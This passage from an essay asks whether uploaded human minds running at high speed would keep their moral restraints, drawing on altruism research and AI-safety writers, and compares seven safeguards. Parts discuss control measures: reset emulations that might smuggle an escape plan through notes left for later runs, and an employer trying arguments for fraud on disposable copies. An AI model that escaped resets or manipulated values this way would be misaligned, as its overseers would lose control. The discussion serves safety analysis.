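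Accepting a killing in a story may therefore have little to do with wanting the best result for everyone. For *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave about 200 students 14 sacrificial dilemmas and three personality questionnaires. Students who accepted more killings tended to score higher on psychopathic traits, on willingness to manipulate people, and on the feeling that life has no meaning. Most of those who accepted killings were presumably not callous, but the results suggest that some chose the utilitarian answer because killing bothered them less, rather than because they cared more about the people it would save.

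The brain-imaging study *Cold or calculating?* tried to separate those explanations. It measured coldness with a questionnaire about aggression and lack of empathy, and calculation with one about how much people enjoy hard thinking. People who scored higher on either trait gave more utilitarian answers, but only coldness was associated with lower activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region that earlier work had linked to guilt and concern for others. Two people can therefore give the same answer even though one overcame a reluctance to kill and the other felt little reluctance to begin with.

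Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018). Their questionnaire of nine statements gives separate scores for instrumental harm (the willingness to hurt some people to help a greater number) and impartial beneficence (the view that everyone's wellbeing should count equally). One statement on impartial beneficence is that people should feel obliged to give a spare kidney to someone who needs it. Among ordinary people, the two scores were only weakly related. Willingness to harm tended to go with psychopathic traits and less concern for others, while impartial beneficence went with more concern.

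A ruthless utilitarian would need a high score on both. Few people seem to combine them, so weak partiality alone is poor evidence of ruthlessness. Questionnaires measure opinions, though, and a person may agree that everyone counts equally without acting on it.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Kidney donors provide better evidence because they have made a sacrifice. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 altruists with 207 other people. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, as well as aid workers, bone marrow donors and people who had risked their lives in rescues.

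Part of the study measured how much money participants would give up for people at different social distances. They imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their dearest friend or relative at number 1 and someone they barely knew at number 100. The amount usually falls as the distance grows, roughly following the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + dN)

where v is the amount given up, V₀ is the amount before any discount for distance, N is the person's place on the list, and d is how steeply the participant discounts distant people. (The study calls this rate k, a letter that stands for speed here.)

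People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a d about a quarter as large as the comparison group's. If V₀ were 85 dollars for everyone and an ordinary person's d were 0.05, he would give up 81 dollars for the person closest to him and 14 dollars for the 100th closest. A donor with a quarter of that d would give up 84 dollars and 38 dollars.

In this example, the donor is more impartial because he values strangers more, not because he values his family less. The calculation assumes the same V₀ for everyone, but other research supports the general picture. Hospital + Healthcare's *Love thy stranger* (2017) reports that the same laboratory had earlier tested 21 donors and 39 matched controls. Kalenscher (2017) explains that donors might see strangers as socially closer than other people do, or see them as equally distant but care more about them. Georgetown University (2017) reports that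 donors felt no closer to strangers but valued them differently.

Kidney donors' impartiality also doesn't seem to harm their relationships. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* found no such harm among the people closest to them.

The donors were not ruthless either. Rhoads and colleagues gave all participants a personality test that includes honesty-humility. People who score low on this trait are more likely to cheat, manipulate and exploit others, and five of the six groups of altruists scored higher on it than the comparison group. The researchers suggest that extraordinary altruism and psychopathy lie at opposite ends of a range in how much people care about others. But the altruists took the test only after they had acted, so giving a kidney might have changed how some of them saw themselves.

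The donors are an imperfect comparison for an emulation that has lost its attachments. Such an emulation might also treat everyone alike, but only because it cared as little about its daughter as about strangers. It would not gain the donors' concern for strangers. The studies of donors are therefore evidence against the idea that impartial people are generally dangerous, but they don't show that someone who became impartial by losing love would be safe.

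### Restraints that do not depend on loved ones

Most people are reluctant to hurt strangers, even when nobody they love would find out. In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014), Molly Crockett and colleagues let people earn money by accepting painful electric shocks for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. On average, participants gave up about 20 pence to spare themselves a shock and about 40 pence to spare the stranger one. The money and the pain were real, but the experiment was short and the harm was minor.

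A faithful emulation would keep this reluctance, since it is part of the brain being copied. But the reluctance may respond partly to the physical act. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend attacks, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. An emulation that can delete a mind by entering a command might feel no such alarm. The pension manager would have lacked this alarm as a human too, because moving money between accounts doesn't feel like violence.

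People also hold back because they think some things are not theirs to control. In his essay on the paperclip machine, Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding human sect that spends its own money on paperclips and stacks them in its own garages. Its neighbours may think this a waste, but most would leave the sect alone, even if they could take the metal and put it to better use. He describes this restraint as part of being nice, which includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it.

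One of Carlsmith's examples resembles a fast emulation's position. Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens, whose society includes something like factory farming. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter them all while escaping. None of the aliens is Fridman's friend or relative, so if this is right, something other than attachment restrains him. But Fridman was only answering an interview question and had no power over anyone. Carlsmith notes that in Yudkowsky's picture, only force and ethics uphold boundaries like the one against killing the aliens, and fast emulations might have little reason to fear force from slow humans.

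Fear of punishment would also survive the scan, but it would deter some emulations much more than others. An employer who keeps complete records of what an emulation does may catch it more often than the police catch human thieves, and can threaten to stop running it. That threat means little to a temporary copy due for deletion in an hour. If such a copy steals for others who will live on, only the threat of punishing them would deter it.

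### Pride and the approval of others

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's social instincts, has proposed that two innate drives underlie much of human morality. The first, which he calls sympathy reward, makes people feel good when others feel good and bad when others suffer. The second, approval reward, makes people feel good when they think that someone they admire would think well of them. Byrnes believes that, through experience, approval reward leads to pride, a concern for honesty, and the habit of following norms in private.

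On this theory, sympathy alone could produce a kind of maximizer. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that cares only about how people feel and straps them all to tables with heroin drips. Approval reward works against that outcome, because someone who takes pride in respecting others' wishes would be ashamed to do it. Neither drive requires having a wife or a daughter. Byrnes sees no need to add love separately, because he thinks the brain produces it by much the same principles.

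Byrnes worries that pride may depend on a slight chance of being caught. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone finding out. Someone who knew they would never be caught might stop picturing this and lose the restraint it provides. People sometimes go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. But Byrnes counters that people can also want to be worthy in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom will catch them in a lie. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. He concludes that such motives can withstand a great imbalance of power, but don't do so automatically.

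The source of a person's pride may affect how long it lasts in an emulation. Byrnes describes two ways a man could become a proud wine expert. He might admire people who love wine and want to be like them, or he might love wine himself and then come to admire others who do. Suppose the manager is honest because her husband admires honesty. After centuries among colleagues who admire cleverness, she could come to take pride in clever frauds. If she is honest mainly because she can't bear muddle and pretence, her honesty depends less on the people around her and would probably last longer.

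Byrnes was writing about designing an AI with brain-like learning, and he presents the theory as a sketch. He also warns that human drives have always operated in people who grew up in human bodies and cultures, at human speed. An emulation would have had that upbringing, an advantage over his AI, but wouldn't go on living under those conditions.

### How human the restraints must be

Even if centuries of work left the engineer with motives his daughter found strange, he would not necessarily be dangerous. Carlsmith argues that an AI's safety depends less on whether it wants the same future as people do than on whether it reliably refuses certain actions. Image-recognition software can be reliable enough for practical use without seeing as humans do, and he thinks the same may be true of an AI's refusals.

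The refusals he has in mind concern the act itself. Someone with a rule against lying asks whether what he is about to say is a lie, not how to minimise the number of lies in the world. He might refuse to lie now even if he knew that refusing would lead him to tell five lies later. An emulated manager with such a rule against stealing would refuse to rob her clients to save malaria patients, however many the money could save, and she wouldn't need to love anyone to refuse.

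A person with both a strong goal and a strict rule may look for a way to reach the goal without technically breaking the rule. Instead of stealing from her clients, the manager might persuade them to sign terms they don't understand. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, and adds that it is harder to predict how strange motives will apply in a new situation. He therefore still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on an AI that has alien motives and is smarter than humans. People could probably predict the manager better than such an AI, at least until her experience became very different from anything they knew.

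### Values under sudden power and novelty

The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that human values could fail even in a well-meaning person. Machine-learning systems often work well on examples like those they learned from and give nearly random answers on very different ones, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are immune to this. If people gained great power very quickly, or had to make choices unlike any their ancestors faced, their moral development might not keep up. Dai was worried about what AI might do to people. One reader restated the problem in a way that closely fits emulation, saying that a person who gained a lot of power, or could think much faster, might well do something terrible.

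Love for one's family could fail in this way too. A mother's protectiveness developed among people who each had one body, and it gives her no clear guidance on whether to delete a copy of herself to pay for her son's schooling. So an emulation that kept its attachments could still judge badly in some new situations.

Dai also expects that others would deliberately try to change people's values. He thinks attack would be easier than defence, because a manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values, while the target has trouble telling manipulation from honest argument. Copying would make the attack easier still. An employer could try a thousand arguments for fraud on a thousand copies of the manager, use the most effective one on the copies that handle clients' money, and reset the test copies so that none of them remembered the other arguments.

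When Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as one of people's safety mechanisms, a reader objected that reflection is the danger, since it can lead anywhere, and that gut feeling is the safeguard that stops people from following it. His example was someone who believes a grand theory that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, but who feels that killing so many people is wrong. He has a point, since the perpetrators of mass killings have often had a theory that justified them. Love for particular people is one of the feelings that can stop someone from acting on such a theory, especially if one of those people belongs to the condemned class.

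Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it. He imagined a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and must decide whether to shut it down. Keeping the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere. He later suggested that gut feeling and reflection should check each other, and that people should feel confused when the two disagree. But he warned that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want.

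Whether feeling or reasoning is the more useful check on an emulation's judgement probably depends on the decision. If the manager finds an argument for robbing ten thousand pensioners, her reluctance is better evidence than the argument, because people have long experience of theft and of excuses for it. If she has to decide how many copies of herself to start, her feelings may be a poor guide and she would do better to think it through. In both cases, though, she would be checking her judgement with the same brain that formed it, and her copies could not give her the independent second opinion that her husband could.

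## Arrangements meant to preserve the attachments

If the pension manager's copies can't replace her husband's judgement, her employer could also emulate him. This is one of seven arrangements that might preserve an emulation's attachments or make up for their loss. Nobody can test any of them yet, so the case for each depends on reasoning and loose comparisons with humans.

### Emulating the family together

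Suppose technicians scan the manager, her husband and their son and run all three at the same speed. A week for her is then a week for them, however fast they run. She sees her son at breakfast, and her husband can object to a payment before she has made thousands more. If her employer wants a hundred managers, it can copy the whole household, so that each copy of her has her own husband and son. This arrangement protects her relationships and her accountability to her family, and probably her concern for them too.

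Scanning the whole family would be hard to justify. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose accepting only volunteers aged 21 to 65, so that everyone is mature enough to decide. The son is only ten, and an early scan would destroy his brain. They would also exclude the researchers' relatives, partly because such people might feel pressure to volunteer. A husband would surely feel more pressure than a researcher's relative if refusing meant losing his wife to a world that runs faster than his own.

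Few emulations could afford this arrangement, either. If the manager's husband and son earned nothing, she would have to pay to run three minds, and only emulations near the top of Hanson's range of wages could do that.

Any group emulated together would also leave people out. The school-leavers in Roberts and Dunbar's study listed about 50 relatives and friends each, so a family of three might leave more than a hundred people behind. Running at high speed, the three could drift away from everyone else without noticing, because they could compare themselves only with each other. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, highlights his prediction that emulations would live in a more conformist and communal society than today's. After a few subjective decades, the husband might object only to what hurt the family. No human marriage has lasted much longer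 than 90 years, so nobody knows whether the couple would still be together after 200.

### Limits on speed

A government could limit emulations to, say, eight times human speed. This would protect their relationships with people who remain biological. Unlike emulating a whole family together, it would also give banks, courts and neighbours time to object.

A cap on speed might cost the economy less than it seems to. Since speed adds little to the cost of an hour's thought, an employer could replace one engineer at k = 1,000 with 125 copies at k = 8 for roughly the same money. Work that divides into separate parts would finish just as soon, and only work that a single mind must do in sequence would take longer. Hanson doubts that fast minds would add much to economic growth, and he lists "overly fast ems" among likely market failures. If he is right, firms without a cap would run emulated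 minds faster than is good even for the economy.

But the 125 engineers would all love the same daughter, so a speed cap alone could leave her with far too many fathers instead of one who is rarely home.

Rival countries might also ignore the cap, and governments might then drop it to keep up, as Shulman warns about costly rules on emulations in general. If Hanson is right about growth, dropping a speed cap would gain a country little in ordinary trade, but it could matter a great deal in a war. During a one-day crisis, a general at k = 1,000 would have nearly three years to think, while one at k = 8 would have eight days. Shulman adds that a government might need emulated police to enforce such rules, and it would then have to keep the police's values stable too.

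The law could instead address time spent at normal speed. A Gizmodo article that quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg raises the question of "time-rate rights", such as whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Such a right would stop an employer from refusing the engineer's request to slow down for his daughter, but it would not help once he stopped asking. A legal duty to slow down would still bring him home, though perhaps reluctantly. Employers would dislike it, because his fast colleagues would have to carry on without him. Hanson expects emulations usually to run faster during leisure than at work, but the daughter needs her father to slow down when he is with her.

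### A copy who stays at home

The engineer could leave one copy at home at normal speed and send others to work. The daughter would keep her father, and the copy at home would keep every part of his attachment to her. The working copies would have no more contact with her than before. They also run fast and make the decisions about bridges, so the arrangement preserves the attachment in the copy with the least opportunity to do harm.

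The copies could take turns. Hanson expects emulations to travel to visit their other copies or swap places with them. But if a home copy and a working copy at k = 1,000 swapped every calendar week, each would work for 19 subjective years before spending a week with the daughter, and she would have to get used to a different copy of her father each week. If copies could merge their memories, a working copy could remember the dinners that the home copy attended. Nobody knows how to do this, and Hanson treats the idea only as a variation on his main scenario.

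The home copy might be more useful as a supervisor. He knows the excuses the others are likely to make, and his family can tell him what they think. The employer could require his signature on any design that affects public safety, such as a bridge. He would be far too slow to follow the work as it happened, but the working copies would have to wait for his signature before anyone built the design. For those decisions, the wait would slow the work about as much as a speed cap would.

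The working copies might also envy the one at home. A copy whose employer worked him hard and gave him nothing in return might try to take back the life the home copy was living.

### Short runs and resets

An operator can also prevent an emulation from changing by ending each run early and starting a fresh copy from the same saved state. Members of Shulman's superorganisms would agree to this. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version in an online thought experiment. The operators find a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability, emulate this "Gandhi-Einstein" at very high speed, and give it the task of making the world safe. After every subjective hour, they reset the emulation to its original state. It can leave notes for the next run in a virtual book or library, but everything else from that hour is lost.

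A stable adult's values hardly change in an hour, so the emulation would love the same people in its millionth run as in its first, and just as much. This arrangement protects concern for a particular person better than the other six.

The notes are a weak point. Readers of the thought experiment pointed out that each run has to read what the earlier ones wrote. If every run added notes that took one minute to read, the sixty-first would spend its whole hour reading. Longer runs, perhaps a subjective week, would leave more time for work, but also more time for the emulation to decide that it didn't want to be reset. It might then use the notes to pass on an escape plan. The notes could also bring back the drift that resets are meant to stop. For example, if one run of the engineer wrote that his daughter was managing well without him, every later run would start by reading that.

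Suppose the operators save the engineer's state when his daughter is eight and use it for ten years. By the end, each run would wake up expecting a child and have to learn that she was 18. The notes could list her exams and her friends, but he would not remember her growing up, and he would forget any conversation with her at the next reset.

The British musician Clive Wearing lived in a partly similar way. In *Forever Today* (2005), his wife, Deborah Wearing, describes how an illness in 1985 left him unable to keep new memories for more than moments. He kept greeting her with delight, as though they had been apart for years. She eventually divorced him and tried to start again elsewhere, but later came back, and they renewed their vows. His love evidently didn't need new memories, but the marriage was very hard on her, and the engineer's daughter might not come back as she did. He was one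 man with severe brain damage who saw his wife often, so the case shows only that love can survive such forgetting.

Resets also weaken accountability. If a run did something wrong, it would no longer exist by the time the family objected, and the next run would know about the objection only if somebody put it in the notes.

People disagree about whether resets are acceptable. Some of Armstrong's readers called them mass murder, while another compared them to surgery that removes some memories. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation is bound by a contract that only the original signed, and whether it would be ethical to end one that refused to keep working. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests a kinder alternative, in which temporary copies finish their task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at a slow, cheap speed. But if the engineer at k = 1,000 retired a copy every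 subjective hour, after one calendar year nearly nine million retired copies would miss his daughter.

Resets would work better combined with a copy at home. Every Sunday night, after dinner, the operators could save the home copy's state and use it to start the next week's workers. All of those workers would remember the dinner, including any complaint from the daughter that he never really listened. Their memories of her would never be more than about a week out of date, and none of them would live long enough to drift away from her.

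This wouldn't differ much from Hanson's economy of temporary copies, each of which he expects to last only a few hours, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). In his book, Hanson estimates that such copies cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. The engineer would have a similar problem, because his home copy spends his time with his daughter and learns little about bridges. An employer would be tempted to keep using an older saved state with better skills.

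### A sheltered setting

Wei Dai suggests having emulated people live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. They would face few situations unlike those they grew up with, and they would be shielded from powerful outsiders who might manipulate them. An AI's final goal would be whatever the group concluded after long reflection. Working out those conclusions would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people. If ordinary people's values later became corrupted, the AI could still fall back on the sheltered group's values.

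The pension manager might live in a copy of her old street, with friends next door and an ordinary working day. This setting would protect her capacity to bond and make her accountable to her neighbours. It would preserve her relationships with her husband and son only if they lived there too or could visit.

*Real Virtuality*, a code of ethics for virtual reality by Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger (2016), reviews evidence that people's environment can influence their psychological states. This evidence somewhat supports the idea that familiar surroundings would help her stay as she was. It also means that whoever designs the street could change her, for example by filling it with neighbours who admire risky investments.

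A critic of Dai's proposal said he would often trust people in a situation over people who reason about it from a safe distance. As an example, he said the journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. A sheltered manager who never met a pensioner without savings might similarly misjudge how bad it is to lose one's savings.

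Defenders of the idea replied that sheltered people could choose any experience they thought they needed, once they felt ready. The critic accepted this, but in his own example, Hitchens tried waterboarding because people who disagreed with him offered to do it. A sheltered group might never hear from anyone who disagreed with it, and so might not know which experiences it lacked.

Another participant observed that these would be ordinary people who behave better because of where they live, and that they would be as vulnerable as anyone else if they left. The setting therefore suits advisers better than someone who has to manage other people's money in the outside world. The residents might also realize they were living in a simulation, which could change how they behaved.

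### Choosing whom to emulate

Feygin and colleagues focus on choosing the person to emulate. They propose an open call for volunteers from all over the world, followed by personality tests long enough to put off anyone who isn't serious. The finalists would then live together with the research team for as long as the project could afford, while the researchers observed their behavior. Feygin and colleagues want candidates who are friendly, compassionate and contented, and would exclude anyone with a conviction for a violent crime, a serious brain injury, or a diagnosis such as antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Antisocial personality disorder involves disregard for other people, so it is clearly relevant to restraint, but bipolar disorder doesn't indicate that someone loves her family less.

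Selection mainly ensures that the emulation starts with the capacity to bond. Months in a shared house could reveal a bully, but they couldn't show how anyone would behave after a century of running at high speed.

The values the paper looks for might not last equally well. One is benevolence, which the paper defines, following a standard classification, as concern for the welfare of people one is often in contact with. After the scan, those people would mostly be colleagues. Another is universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, which seems less likely to fade when a person loses touch with home.

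Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate several people from different cultures, who could support one another through an experience nobody else had shared. They also suggest emulating a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one emulation behaves dangerously. If each of five emulations has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does, but less than a 1 per cent chance that three or more do. The group is therefore much safer than a single emulation if it can act only by majority vote, but more dangerous if each member can act alone.

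These chances may not be independent, since the members would share the same speed, the same isolation and perhaps the same profession. Shulman, writing about teams of emulated inspectors, would give each member a separate way to alert the outside world, so that a single honest member could raise the alarm. But Feygin and colleagues also want people who are passive and dislike conflict. Though pleasant to live with, such people might be slow to accuse a colleague of fraud.

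Any strict selection also raises the question of whom the group represents. Wei Dai has pointed out that choosing people for their philosophical competence would produce far too many atheists, and many believers would object to giving such a group great power.

### Simulated relatives

An employer could also provide programs that imitate the manager's family. In 2016 Hanson expected intelligent simulated characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds. Language models have since made convincing conversation cheap, so a passable imitation of her husband might cost very little, but it would not care about her.

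If nobody told her about the substitution, she might go on loving her real husband for longer, because the imitation would keep reminding her of him. But he would get nothing from it. He could fall ill without her knowing, while she discussed the garden with a program. If she found out, she would have reason to doubt every later message from home, including the real ones.

Hanson expects that emulations will usually be able to verify whom they are talking to, which would make this deception harder. He also expects them to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and be especially loyal. If her husband asked where some money had come from, the manager might answer honestly in case the question was a test. That would restrain her, but out of fear of her employer, who might not object to a profitable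 fraud.

She might also knowingly accept a simulation. In the South Korean television documentary *Meeting You* (2020), Jang Ji-sung used a headset to meet a virtual version of her young daughter, who had died. She knew the child was simulated and still described the meeting as happy. A few minutes with a headset is weak evidence about living with a simulated child for years. That might comfort a mother, or it might keep her from forming new ties.

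A better version would put the real husband in control. He could decide what the program objected to, read its reports, and correct it when it misrepresented him. The program would then act on his behalf and could follow the manager's decisions at her speed. At k = 1,000, though, it would speak for him for 19 subjective years between weekly corrections, and would often have to guess his views. If the employer could secretly alter the program, the husband would have no real control over it.

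### The arrangements compared

The table lists what each arrangement protects when it works as intended, and how it is most likely to fail.

| Arrangement | What it protects best | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate the family together | Relationships, and accountability within the family | The whole family loses touch with everyone else |
| Cap speed or require time at normal speed | Relationships, and accountability to family and outsiders | Employers run more copies instead, and rivals ignore the rules |
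| Keep one copy at home | All four parts, but only in the home copy | The working copies remain without contact |
| Short runs and resets | Capacity to bond, and concern for particular people | Memories go out of date while the family moves on |
| A sheltered setting | Capacity to bond, and accountability to neighbours | Residents misjudge a world they don't live in |
| Careful selection and mutual checks | Capacity to bond, and accountability within the group | Later conditions change everyone in the same way |
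| Simulated relatives | Concern for particular people, for a time | Whoever controls the simulation can misuse it |
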